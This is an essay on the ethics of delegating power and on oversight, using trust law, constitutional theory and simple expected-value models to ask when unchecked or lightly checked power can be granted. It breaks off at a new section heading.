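# Oversight, Incentives and the Ethics of Delegating Power

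## What it means to delegate power and to oversee it

Delegating power means giving a person or body the authority to make decisions on other people's behalf. Shareholders do it when they appoint a board, and citizens do it when they elect a mayor. The people who delegate usually benefit because someone with more time or skill does the work. They also risk harm, because the recipient may be dishonest, careless or incompetent. Whether they should delegate depends on what they know about the recipient's motives and judgement, and on who will be able to watch, correct, punish or remove the recipient later.

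A child's inheritance held in trust is a small example of delegated power. In a trust, one person (the trustee) owns and manages property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). Paula Armitage became a beneficiary in October 1984, when she was 17. Her family had split an estate between Paula and her mother, and trustees took charge of Paula's share, some farmland and £30,000. Until she turned 25, they could save the income or pay it out to her, as they thought best. From 25 she would receive the income, and at 40 the capital. She later sued the trustees, and in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) the England and Wales Court of Appeal had to decide what trustees owe a beneficiary.

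The trustees are the *holders*, the people or bodies that receive the delegated power. Paula is a *grantor*, the person or group that delegates the power or on whose behalf someone else delegates it. The definition includes delegation on someone's behalf to cover cases like Paula's. Lawyers drew up the trust and a judge approved it for her while she was under age, yet the court treated her as one of the people who had made it.

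*Discretion* is the range of choices a holder may make without asking permission. Paula's trustees had a good deal of it. They could run a farming business on her land, hire managers for it, and decide without anyone's approval whether to save the income or pay it out. But the trust deed barred them from using the fund to benefit Paula's mother or grandmother unless the fund got full value in return.

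What counts as misuse of power depends partly on how much discretion the holder has. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast two models of delegation. In the principal-agent model, which political scientists borrowed from the economics of employment, the holder is an instrument of the grantor's will, and any departure from what the grantor wants is a failure. In the trustee model, the grantor expects the holder to use independent judgement, so the holder can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the powers of the office and served its purpose. Grant and Keohane think the principal-agent model fits public office badly because officials, unlike employees, make rules that bind the people they work for, and because officials are often chosen for having more expertise than the people who choose them. Judges are their clearest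 case, since a judge who bent the law to please the government that appointed them would be failing at the job.

### Accountability

Accountability is the usual word for the relation between a holder and a grantor who can respond to what the holder does. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines A as accountable to B if there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and if formal or informal rules empower B to sanction or reward A for what A does in that role. In this sense, employees are accountable to their employers, and company boards to their stockholders. A *sanction* is a loss imposed on the holder for misuse, such as dismissal, a fine or prosecution.

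Accountability requires both conditions. A gangster can punish a shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper has no duty to act for the gangster and so is not accountable to him. A king who swears at his coronation to serve his people has taken on a duty, but he is not accountable either if nobody can punish him for breaking the oath. Grant and Keohane draw a similar line in international affairs. The great powers of nineteenth-century Europe restrained each other by threatening war, which Grant and Keohane do not count as accountability because it involved no standards that the parties recognised and no agreed right to judge. They also require that the grantor have information about what the holder did, which Fearon's two conditions leave implicit. Without that information, the grantor can make little use of the right to punish.

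Fearon regards the definition as the easy part. The harder questions are what the holder is accountable *for*, which sanctions or rewards the grantor has, and how far those incentives lead the holder to do what the grantor would want. Paula's case depended on the first of these. Her trustees had hired a company owned by her mother and grandmother to farm her land. She alleged that the trustees failed to supervise it. The land sold in 1987 for £299,000, £175,000 less than its valuation when the family divided the estate. She alleged that the trustees never properly asked why, although her mother's land had risen in value over the same period. But the trust deed freed each trustee from liability for any loss except one caused by "his own actual fraud".

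The court upheld the clause. Lord Justice Millett accepted that a trust cannot exist without certain basic duties, including honesty and good faith. He did not include skill, care and diligence among them, so a trust deed can excuse a trustee who lacks them. Paula's claim, as her lawyers had drafted it, amounted to a charge of neglect, so the clause protected the trustees. The judges were answering preliminary questions and never decided whether the trustees had been careless. Her trustees were accountable to her by Fearon's definition, but she had no claim against them for any money they lost through incompetence.

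### The four abilities inside "oversight"

People use the word "oversight" for the ability to see what a holder of power does, to block it, to punish the holder for it, or to remove the holder, but someone may have some of these abilities without the others. *Monitoring* means finding out what the holder does or what results from it. *Oversight*, strictly, is monitoring combined with the ability to correct, sanction or remove the holder. A citizen who reads in a foreign newspaper that the president has emptied the treasury, but can do nothing about it, has monitored the president without overseeing him.

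Blocking an act can mean stopping it before it takes effect or undoing it afterwards. Timing matters more to Grant and Keohane, who use "accountability" only for what happens after the fact. They class the presidential veto in the United States Constitution as one of the "checks and balances" because it can stop a bill before it becomes law, whereas impeachment deals with an official for something already done. They add that the two overlap in their effects, since a power holder who expects a sanction later may behave better now. Oversight, as used here, includes both.

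The law of trusts supplies all four abilities. Under an Oklahoma statute on breaches of trust, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a court can order a trustee to produce accounts. It can also forbid a breach before it happens, void one that has already happened, make the trustee repay money, deny the trustee pay, and suspend or remove the trustee. The table compares a trustee under such a law with three other holders of power. The mayor serves a fixed term, and the judge sits on a lower United States federal court.

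| Holder | Can others see? | Can others block or undo? | Can others punish? | Can others remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Yes, a court can order accounts | Yes, a court can forbid or void an act | Yes, a court can order repayment or cut pay | Yes, a court can |
| Elected mayor | Mostly, through public records, meetings and the press | In part, through the council and the courts | In part, by prosecution for crimes or defeat at the polls | Yes, though often only at the next election |
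| Life-tenured judge | Mostly, through open hearings and written reasons | Yes, a higher court can reverse a ruling | Rarely, and for crimes rather than rulings | Rarely, by impeachment for grave misconduct |
| Absolute monarch | Only as far as the monarch allows | No | No | No |

Someone who delegates power can keep the ability to undo some acts that she cannot punish. The clause in Paula's trust deed took away most of her power to make a careless trustee pay, but it covered only "loss or damage". Millett pointed out that if one of the trustees had bought her land for himself, even at a fair price, she could still have had the sale set aside.

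For the mayor, nearly everything depends on election day. *Federalist No. 57*, an essay by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison defending the proposed American constitution, describes how this works for members of the House of Representatives. Before the habits of office can wear away their sense of obligation, members have to think ahead to the day when their power ends and the voters review how they used it. They then go back to being ordinary citizens unless they have earned another term. Theorists still argue over whether voters use elections mostly to punish bad conduct or mostly to choose better people. Fearon's subtitle draws this contrast, and *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) returns to it.

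The monarch in the last row has *unchecked power*, meaning power whose use nobody else can block, correct, punish or end. The definition deliberately leaves out seeing, because a monarch who publishes every decree is as unchecked as one who rules in secret. Subjects can always revolt, so it seems historically right that hardly any ruler has been unchecked in the strictest sense. But a revolt is closer to the great powers' threats of war than to a court's removal of a trustee, because it is dangerous and isn't a recognised way to end a reign. A monarch who rules by right of birth is also an odd holder of power, since nobody delegated it.

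The table also doesn't settle who should have these abilities. In Grant and Keohane's example, World Bank officers see themselves as answerable to their superiors and ultimately to the states that set up the Bank. Its critics call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the people its policies affect. Both can be right, because the officers are thinking of those who granted the power and the critics are thinking of those who live under it. Overseers may need overseeing too, which is the point of the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

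### Wanting the wrong things and not knowing enough

Someone given power can fail by wanting the wrong things or by not knowing enough to achieve the right ones. In *The Federalist 62*, published in February 1788, Madison wrote that good government needs fidelity to the happiness of the people and knowledge of how to bring it about. He thought that most governments were short of fidelity, but that American governments had neglected knowledge. He blamed much of the country's trouble on blunders by legislators whose "heads rather than the hearts" were at fault, and cited as evidence the many laws passed to repeal, explain or amend earlier ones. In *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier finds the same two requirements in private life. On her account, trusting people partly means believing in their goodwill and competence, and that belief is why we are willing to give them discretion over things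 we care about. We can be right about their goodwill and wrong about their competence, or the reverse.

Millett held that a trustee who sets out to benefit someone outside the trust is dishonest even if he takes nothing for himself. But a trustee who knowingly exceeds his powers, honestly believing this is best for the beneficiary, commits a breach of trust and not a fraud.

Faithlessness and ignorance need different remedies. Madison proposed a second chamber, the Senate, to guard against faithless legislators, because a plot to betray the public would then need the agreement of two separate bodies, and the less alike they were, the less likely they would be to collude. Sanctions also work against faithlessness, since they change what a selfish holder of power stands to gain, but they do much less about ignorance. The threat of a fine may push a lazy trustee to read the accounts, but it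 will not help one who has read them and cannot understand them. Madison attributed ignorant lawmaking to assemblies whose members came from private occupations, served for a short time and had no lasting reason to study the laws or the interests of the country, so the natural remedy is a longer term of office.

According to *Federalist No. 57*, the most effective way to keep rulers virtuous is to limit how long they serve before they must answer to the people. Short terms guard against bad motives, but they give an official less time to build up knowledge. Madison believed the Constitution avoided this problem because the Senate would both supply knowledge and be a check on betrayal. But this took two chambers, and a family choosing a trustee for a teenager cannot easily set up a second body.

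Courts and legislatures also treat the two failures differently. Under the English limitation statute that applied to Paula's claim, a beneficiary has six years to sue over an honest breach of trust, leaving aside cases of deliberate concealment, but faces no time limit for a dishonest one. The rules for removing a trustee depend less on this distinction. The Utah Code, in *Removal of trustee* (2025), allows a court to remove a trustee for a serious breach, but also for unfitness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries. Nobody has to prove a bad motive. This makes sense if removal is meant to protect the grantor, since an honest trustee can also keep losing money.

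Lawyers disagree about where to draw the line between the failures. Millett saw a difference in kind between fraud and negligence, however gross the negligence. Legal systems descended from Roman law equate gross negligence with fraud, and Jersey passed a law in 1989 that stops trustees from excluding their liability for gross negligence. Millett acknowledged a widespread view that clauses like the one in Paula's deed had gone too far, especially for professionals who charge for their services, but he left any change to Parliament. *Trustee Exemption Clauses*, a Law Commission report of July 2006, made the milder recommendation that paid trustees take reasonable steps to make sure the person setting up the trust understands such a clause before it is included. A grantor could still give up protection against incompetence, but she would know she was doing so.

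Disloyalty and carelessness can look the same from outside. The value of Paula's land could have fallen by £175,000 because a trustee favoured her mother, because a trustee was not paying attention, or for other reasons even though the trustee did everything right. The court went through her allegations one at a time and repeatedly found them consistent with "honest incompetence". One concerned a note in which a trustee, by then dead, seemed to think it undesirable for Paula to have too much income. Millett said the note called for an explanation, but that he could think of several innocent ones. A grantor who can see results but not reasons may know that something has gone wrong without knowing which remedy to use.

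### Three questions about any grant

This uncertainty raises three questions for anyone who delegates power. When, if ever, is it acceptable to grant unchecked power? How does the answer depend on the holder's limits, given that a well-meaning person who knows little might need as much oversight as someone with bad intentions? And can institutions replace character, so that with the right courts, elections and penalties it would hardly matter what sort of person held office?

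*Federalist No. 57* gives an early answer to the last of these. It says a constitution should first find rulers wise enough to see the common good and virtuous enough to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold power. It offers no precautions for keeping them wise. It also concedes that duty, gratitude, interest and ambition together might be too weak to control "the caprice and wickedness of man", and asks what more human prudence could devise.

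## Weighing a grant of power against the alternatives

Suppose a family has £90,000 in a savings account for a child and is considering letting a trustee invest it however he likes. A reliable trustee would add £10,000 to the fund, and a bad one would lose or steal all of it. The family could instead leave the money where it is. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative, but they show how the size of the possible loss affects how much confidence a grantor needs.

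Let *t* be the chance that the holder is reliable, *B* the benefit if he uses the power well, and *H* the harm if he abuses it. Refusing the grant counts as 0. The expected value of the grant is then *tB* − (1 − *t*)*H*, which is positive when *t* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Here *B* is £10,000 and *H* is £90,000, so the family needs to be more than 90% sure of the trustee. At 85% it should refuse, even though the trustee is probably reliable. If a hundred families in that position went ahead, we would expect 85 to gain a total of £850,000 and the other 15 to lose a total of £1.35 million.

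Oversight lowers the threshold for granting power. Suppose the family hires an accountant who checks the trustee's dealings and can reverse the bad ones. She prevents a share *d* of the harm, but she also reduces the benefit of a good trustee by *k*, because he spends time justifying himself and misses some investments. Good use is now worth *B* − *k* and abuse does (1 − *d*)*H* of harm, so *t* must exceed (1 − *d*)*H* / (*B* − *k* + (1 − *d*)*H*). If *d* is 0.8 and *k* is 1, the threshold falls to 67%.

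But if half of the money the accountant would have saved can't be recovered by the time she sees the accounts, *d* drops to 0.4 and the bar goes back up to 86%.

| Arrangement | Value of good use | Cost of abuse | *t* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accountant | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Accountant who acts in time | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| Accountant who is often too late | 9 | 54 | 86% |

The accountant has the same legal powers in both cases. If a family asked only whether she could reverse a transaction, and not how soon she would learn of it, they would badly overestimate their protection.

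The test is crude because it sorts holders of power into good and bad, when many are neither. A financial adviser, for example, may charge more than the client would like and still leave the client better off.

### A capable holder with different aims

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when it makes sense to delegate to someone like this adviser. The paper is about AI systems, and in particular about when a system's values are close enough to ours for us to hand it a decision. But its worked examples are about two people, Alice and Bob, and the mathematics would apply to a trustee too.

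In the model, a holder's *accuracy* is how good his beliefs are, his *alignment* is how closely his aims match the grantor's, and his *reach* is the options available to him. The grantor may be unsure about all three. Each party picks the option with the highest expected value, judged by his or her own beliefs and aims. The model contains no oversight, so if Alice delegates to Bob, he decides and she must accept the result.

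Alice would need an extraordinary amount of trust in Bob to let him decide everything. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the two have the same aims, delegating every possible decision is rational for Alice only if, for any quantity, learning that Bob expects it to be at least some amount would lead her to expect at least that amount too. If their aims may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition, given some technical assumptions about the range of acts. Alice must be sure in advance that if she learned exactly what Bob believed and wanted, and then preferred one act to another, he would prefer it too.

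A grant limited to one kind of decision needs much less. In one example, Alice will face a bet on whether it rains, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Bob will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks his estimates are far too cautious, and is certain that it will rain if he says 60% and stay dry if he says 40%. Bob will sometimes turn down a bet she would have wanted him to take, but on average she never does worse by letting him choose than by choosing herself, whatever odds the bet offers.

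Different aims can also outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice may open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and averages 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Across the twelve possible cases in the paper's table, Alice would average about 1.92 if Bob decided, so she should keep the decision. (The paper's printed scores show a much wider gap than its table supports, but the conclusion is the same.) If Bob shared her aims, she would average about 2.33. His information would therefore raise her average by about 0.33, but the difference in aims lowers it by about 0.42.

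The paper's main example of a misaligned expert who *is* worth using contains an error. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it shut, since opening it loses $12.50 on average. Bob can again rule out one wrong value, and doubling a sum less than doubles how much it matters to him. His choices would make Alice about $23 on average before his fee. But the paper gives him a fixed fee of $50 and concludes that Alice should still delegate, which would leave her about $27 worse off than doing nothing. Bob would still be worth using for any fee below $23, despite being misaligned.

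The case is cleaner when two agents differ only in reach. Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones. If each faces one box at random, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged her a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice could sensibly delegate even if Bob were trying to hurt her, as long as his worst option was better for her than her best one.

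They add that reach can make things much worse too. I would expect this to be the usual case in government,

 since an army that can defeat a stronger invader can also overthrow a stronger parliament. If extra reach multiplies *B* and *H* by the same amount, the bar in the family's test stays at 90%. If it doubles the harm and leaves the benefit alone, the bar rises to about 95%.

### Hume's knave

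David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed a much harsher rule than the expected-value test. Political writers had made it a maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The designer must then make it in the interest of greedy and ambitious people to serve the public. Otherwise, our only protection is "the good-will of our rulers", which amounts to "no security at all".

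Hume found it strange that we should assume everyone is a knave in politics when most people are not. He explained this by how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains someone acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for anything that helps the party, and he soon learns to despise complaints from the other side. Assemblies also decide by majority, so once self-interest sways more than half the members, the whole body acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

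The point about voting is weaker than it looks because it depends on a parenthetical claim, which Hume does not defend, that self-interest will always sway the majority. If most members of an assembly were reliably honest, they would outvote the knaves. The point about honour seems better, but it is about parties. Hume thought people were generally more honest in private than in public life, so his argument gives voters more reason to treat a ruling party's members as knaves than it gives a family to treat a lone trustee as one.

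Hume's main example also leaves some room for virtue. The House of Commons controlled the money the king's government needed, and could have used that control to strip the crown of its powers one by one. Hume thought it held back because the crown had many offices to give away and individual members wanted them. But he said the crown could win the votes it needed when "the honest and disinterested part of the house" helped.

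### Writing the contract for a rogue

If the family took Hume's maxim as a forecast, it would set *t* at 0 and never appoint a trustee, unless it could find sanctions that made a thief invest well. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explain why the maxim need not be a forecast in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Someone who wants a house built will ask about builders' reputations and will not hire one who seems likely to cheat. Even when she trusts the builder she chooses, she may have a lawyer write the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect her if he turns out to be one. She still has to decide separately whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee.

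This gives the maxim a sensible but limited role. The grantor uses her honest estimate of *t* to decide whether to hire anyone, and imagines a knave when she designs the checks.

Brennan and Buchanan also argue for more cynicism when comparing whole systems of rules, because people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better than average do good. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price, so the average price is halfway between the two. The loss to society rises with the square of the shortfall in output, so a monopolist who charged the average price would do a quarter of the damage of a full profit-maximiser. But the average damage is half that of a full profit-maximiser, since half the monopolists do the full damage and the other half do none. An economist who treated every monopolist as average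 would therefore underestimate the damage by a factor of two.

The mathematics is right, but it does not justify assuming that every holder of power is a knave. On the same formula, an economist would get the correct total by assuming that every monopolist cuts output about 71% as much as a profit-maximiser does. Brennan and Buchanan claim only that something reasonably close to the profit-maximising model may be justified. And a grantor who can estimate *t* and *H* separately does not need to imagine a typical holder, because the expected-value test already counts the full harm of abuse, which is why the family's bar is 90% and not 50%.

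Brennan and Buchanan's argument about who seeks office is a reason to lower *t* itself. They expect political power to attract people in much the same way as a government auction of a monopoly, where the person who means to exploit the monopoly most fully will be among the highest bidders. A grantor who assumes candidates are as honest as the general population may therefore be too optimistic.

Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, denies that self-interest is the worst case. Someone malicious or erratic would do more damage than someone who wanted money. He also doubts that rules that work for selfish people will always work for better ones. A market relies on prices to show what things cost, and a kind-hearted butcher who gives meat away makes those prices less accurate. If selfish officials and public-spirited ones need different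 rules, the designer has to judge which sort she is likely to get. Kornhauser notes that Brennan later gave up the position he had defended with Buchanan.

### The risks of precaution

Brennan and Buchanan concede that tight rules have drawbacks. A constitutional ban on budget deficits might stop politicians from borrowing for their own advantage, but it might also stop a far-sighted one from steadying the economy. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule builds a general objection on drawbacks like this in *The Constitution of Risk*.

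Vermeule first makes the strongest case he can for caution. In the chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, he distinguishes two designers who might follow Hume. One has some idea how many officials are bad and gives extra weight to the damage they do. The other has no idea, and so picks the rules whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call *maximin*. Vermeule also grants that it may be too late to act after an abuse, and that in extreme cases an abuse can prevent its own correction. The earlier example of the late accountant illustrates the first problem, and the second would arise if the trustee could also dismiss her.

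His reply, in the chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, draws heavily on the 1780s debate over standing armies. Opponents of the proposed American constitution wanted to forbid a peacetime army, because rulers or generals might use it to seize power. Hamilton answered that a defenceless country would invite invasion, so the ban would replace one danger with another. It might even defeat its own purpose, since a foreign conqueror would destroy liberty just as surely as a domestic despot. Hamilton also expected the ban to fail in practice, because insurrections had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to raise troops.

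Vermeule takes from the debate the idea that the best amount of abuse is more than zero, because any discretion wide enough to be useful can also be misused, though he does not claim that Hamilton was right about all of this. Sometimes it is better to accept a risk and correct the harm afterwards. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the United States Supreme Court let a board of physicians both investigate doctors for misconduct and judge the charges, leaving it to the doctors to show bias in particular cases. That seems reasonable when a court can reverse a biased ruling, but waiting to correct the harm would be a poor way to deal with a coup.

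Vermeule is less convincing when he suggests that checks on presidents may help cause dictatorship. The argument is that checks produce deadlock, and a frustrated public then welcomes a strongman who will remove them. Some evidence from Latin America fits this, but José Antonio Cheibub has argued that the countries with independently elected presidents were less stable to begin with. Vermeule himself calls the evidence uncertain. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a critical review, complains that he concedes the danger is remote but keeps returning to it. Vermeule also reports the claim that a constitution designed for knaves tends to produce them, which would mean that precautions lower *t*.

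He concludes that a designer should weigh the risks of acting and of not acting in the same way, which he calls the "mature position" after the economist Albert Hirschman. In the expected-value test, refusing a grant is therefore not always worth 0. If refusing is worth *A*, *t* must exceed (*A* + *H*)/(*B* + *H*). If *B* is still 10, *H* is still 90, and having no army carries an expected loss of 20 (*A* = −20), the bar for trusting the generals falls from 90% to 70%.

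### Submitting to an unchecked ruler

Thomas Hobbes and John Locke disagreed about what *A* is when the grant is total power over a country. In *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English civil wars, Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them would live in a war of all against all. He thought the worst that a ruler does to his people in general is slight compared with the miseries of civil war.

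In a passage that Brennan and Buchanan quote, Hobbes says that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, the most decent person would have to suspect everyone and act first, because we cannot tell the two apart. Brennan and Buchanan illustrate this with a game in which a player cares slightly about others, valuing someone else's dollar at ten cents. She will cooperate only if she expects about 90% of the people she meets to do the same. Otherwise she protects herself by behaving selfishly, and so does everyone like her.

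If life without a ruler is worth −50, the chance of a decent ruler needed to justify accepting one falls to 40%. If it is worth −90, as bad as the worst ruler, any ruler with some chance of being decent is worth having. Hobbes also thought that placing a check on the ruler would not remove unchecked power, because whoever held the check would then have it.

In section 93 of *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke ridicules the idea that people would leave the state of nature, his term for life without a common authority, by agreeing that all but one of them should live under laws. That one person would keep his natural freedom and gain power and impunity as well. Locke says that accepting this bargain is like taking care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

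Hobbes and Locke disagree partly about facts. Locke's state of nature is milder than Hobbes's because reason teaches people that they ought not to harm one another, so *A* is higher. Locke also thought *H* was larger than Hobbes allowed, because a king with a hundred thousand men at his command can do far more harm than a neighbour who robs you, and nothing guarantees that the king's intentions are any better.

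Locke also denied that submission gets people out of the state of nature. People leave it by setting up a judge who can settle their disputes and put right their injuries, and anyone without such a judge is still in it. A subject whom the king has wronged has nobody to appeal to. So the king's subjects remain in the state of nature with him, even if they have left it with one another.

The larger disagreement is about which alternatives to compare. Hobbes compared the unchecked ruler with civil war, while Locke also considered a government under law. The family's choice also depends on the comparison. A trustee who is 95% likely to be reliable is worth £5,000 on average with no oversight, which beats the savings account, but the same trustee with a prompt accountant is worth £7,650. The family would do better without the accountant only if it were more than about 98.6% sure the trustee was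 reliable.

A country in the middle of a civil war may have no working courts to restrain a ruler, and then Hobbes's comparison between unchecked rule and civil war is the relevant one. But the war will end, and courts may become possible. People who have granted unchecked power cannot take it back then, so they need to count the years in which they could have had a limited government among the things they give up.

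## Judging whether the holder's motives can be relied on

A family that must be 90% sure of a trustee before appointing him could overestimate his honesty for three reasons. He may never have been honest. The post may attract dishonest people, so that the family is choosing from a worse group than it realises. Or he may be honest when he starts and be corrupted by the power. References and old accounts can expose someone who was always dishonest, but they can't show whether power will corrupt an honest trustee later.

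### What a clean record proves

Suppose the family knows nothing about the trustee and thinks he is equally likely to be reliable or a knave in Hume's sense. An accountant checks the books every quarter, and after ten quarters she has found nothing wrong. Assume for simplicity that a reliable trustee would always produce that record. A knave who knows the accountant is coming would usually behave too. If he behaves well in 95% of quarters, his chance of getting through all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

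Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the family's new estimate. If *t* is the starting chance that he is reliable, *q* is the chance that a knave behaves well in any one period, and *n* is the number of clean periods, the new estimate is *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*ⁿ). After two and a half years of perfect accounts, this comes to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 63%, still far short of the 90% the family needs.

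Suppose the family somehow learns how the trustee behaved in ten quarters when he believed that nobody would ever check. A knave might have only a 50% chance of behaving well in each quarter, so his chance of behaving well in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. If the trustee did behave well in all ten, the same formula raises the family's confidence that he is not a knave from 50% to above 99%.

| What a knave believes | Chance he behaves well in one period | Estimate after ten clean periods | Clean periods needed to reach 90% |
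|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will certainly catch him | 100% | 50% | No number is enough |
| Someone is watching | 95% | 63% | 43 |
| Someone is watching half the time | 72.5% | 96% | 7 |
| Nobody is watching | 50% | 99.9% | 4 |

The better the accountant is at deterring theft, the less the family can learn about the trustee's character from her clean reports. If the family dismissed her after ten good quarters because it thought he had proved himself, it would be relying on a record that was largely due to her oversight.

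A family can sometimes find out how a trustee behaved when he thought nobody was looking, perhaps from people who used to work under him. It could also test him secretly. Even if a knave suspected half of the tests, ten clean results would raise the estimate to 96%. But the stakes have to be realistic, because a patient knave might leave £50 alone in an empty room while he waits for the £90,000, and the test would then reveal almost nothing.

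### Who wants the job

The family could improve on its starting guess of 50% if it knew how honest people generally are, but the people who apply for a post may differ from everyone else. Suppose that 90% of adults are reliable, and that 2% of reliable people and 10% of knaves would apply. Out of 1,000 adults, 18 reliable people and 10 knaves apply, so only 64% of the applicants are reliable. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Brennan and Buchanan compare political office to an auctioned monopoly, which is one reason to expect adverse selection in politics.

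In *Politics and Moral Character*, the philosopher Bernard Williams considers politicians who lie, break promises or make deals with distasteful allies for a worthwhile aim, rather than those who take bribes. He thinks a politician who always refused to do such things could not seriously pursue even the moral aims of politics. But he also thinks that only people who are reluctant to do them when they are necessary have much chance of holding back when they aren't. Voters therefore need politicians who can do disagreeable things and still mind doing them, but a job that requires such things may mostly attract people who don't mind.

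Williams reports a widespread belief that politics selects "at least for cynicism and perhaps for brutality". He offers no data for it, and calls the question of how to get decent politicians largely empirical. He suggests that systems without a settled way of passing on power tend to select for the ruthless. He also suggests that a system that rewards ambition too early in a career may lose people of better judgement, so it helps to have honourable jobs below the top one. He is less sure that publicity helps, because it also encourages hypocrisy.

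He also points out that a politician's motives are hard to read even from public conduct. Trying to stay in office is a proper part of the job, and outsiders often can't tell whether a politician who declines to resign is protecting a worthwhile project or a career.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, tested who wants power when it brings them no money. Each subject had $12.30 and could spend up to $2 of it on the power to change a partner's earnings. Spending more widened the range of changes the subject could make. In some rounds subjects could only raise the partner's earnings, in others only lower them, and in others do either. Gidseg then repeated the game with points that were worth nothing.

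Many subjects paid as much for power over worthless points as for power over money, and they often bought more power than they used. Gidseg concludes that they liked having the choice. She sorted the subjects into four types.

| Type | Share of subjects | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 28% | Bought power and never lowered a partner's earnings |
| Capricious | 37% | Raised earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
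| Malevolent | 10% | Bought power and never raised a partner's earnings |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once at most |

Among Gidseg's subjects who bought power more than once, about 37% were benevolent and 13% malevolent, which doesn't support the idea that mostly cruel people want power. But the largest group was capricious. Gidseg suggests that the selfish subjects, who hardly wanted power, might have been the best people to give it to. About a third of them bought power once, and those who did always used it to help, by larger amounts than anyone else. She found no good way to identify the types in advance. The only personal traits that reliably affected behaviour were openness and agreeableness, and people who scored higher on either tended to spend more on power.

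The game was very different from an election. Players didn't have to campaign for power or defeat a rival, and they couldn't make money from it, so the game left out the people Brennan and Buchanan worry about most. But it does suggest that a grantor can't assume that someone who wants power without being paid for it has good motives.

An office also outlasts the person who first holds it. In *Living Together*, the philosopher David Schmidtz asks readers to imagine concentrated power in the hands of the worst ruler they can remember, and adds that it has a history of falling into such hands. He thinks political theorists should ask how much power people like that would ideally have, but too often ask how much an ideal ruler would have. The Econlib blogger who quotes this passage learned a similar test from his father, who opposed the PATRIOT Act, the American security law of 2001, because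 he would not have wanted Hillary Clinton to have the powers it created.

The question suits offices because their creators can't choose every future holder. If an office will have ten holders, and each has an independent 95% chance of being reliable, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be unreliable. The question suits a family less well, since the family is appointing one particular person and can write the trust so that his powers end with him. Designing every office for the worst ruler in memory also takes powers away from good rulers, a drawback that Vermeule identified in other precautions.

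### Plato on power without accountability

Plato thought that choosing rulers well would not be enough. In the *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), he has an Athenian visitor argue that no young person who answers to nobody could bear the highest office on earth. Such power would fill his mind with folly and make his closest friends hate him. The Athenian compares giving a soul too much power to putting too large a sail on a ship.

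In the next book the Athenian makes the claim without mentioning youth. He tells a myth in which the god Cronos knew that no human being could have unaccountable control of all human affairs without becoming full of pride and injustice. Cronos therefore put spirits in charge of cities, just as we put people, rather than oxen, in charge of oxen. Since cities no longer have these spirits, Plato wants them to obey law, which he describes as the ordering of reason. He thinks officials should serve the law, and the highest office should go to whoever obeys it best.

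In Book 9 of the Laws, Plato explains why law is only the second-best ruler. He says human nature is not good enough both to know what benefits a city and always to be willing to do it. Even someone who had the knowledge would end up putting his private interest first if he ruled without having to answer to anyone. A person born by divine favour with both the knowledge and the will would need no laws over him, because law deals with what usually happens and can't foresee every case. But Plato thinks such people exist nowhere, or hardly at all, so cities must settle for law.

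His evidence is mostly historical. Sparta survived, he says, because it had two kings where its neighbours had one, gave a council of 28 elders an equal say in the most important matters, and later added officials called ephors as a further check. He criticises the lawgivers of Argos and Messene for thinking an oath was enough to restrain a young king.

But Plato's account of Persia fits a weaker claim better. Cyrus's sons grew up in a household where nobody was allowed to oppose them and everyone had to praise whatever they did. When they inherited the empire, one killed the other and then lost the throne. Darius, who was not a king's son and had no such upbringing, ruled well, but he raised his own son Xerxes the way Cyrus's sons had been raised, with similar results. Plato admires how Cyrus and Darius used their enormous power. He notes that Cyrus let advisers speak freely and that Darius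 shared power with the six companions who had helped him seize it. These examples suggest that people go wrong when nobody has ever contradicted them and that a few powerful people have the sense to keep critics around, but a handful of kings can't show that no human soul could bear unaccountable power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) describes the passage on Sparta as a warning against entrusting too much power to one corruptible person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* goes further and credits the dialogue with the principle that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Those words come from Lord Acton, the nineteenth-century British historian. His full dictum begins with the milder claim that "power tends to corrupt", and experimenters can at least look for such a tendency.

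### Leaders dividing money

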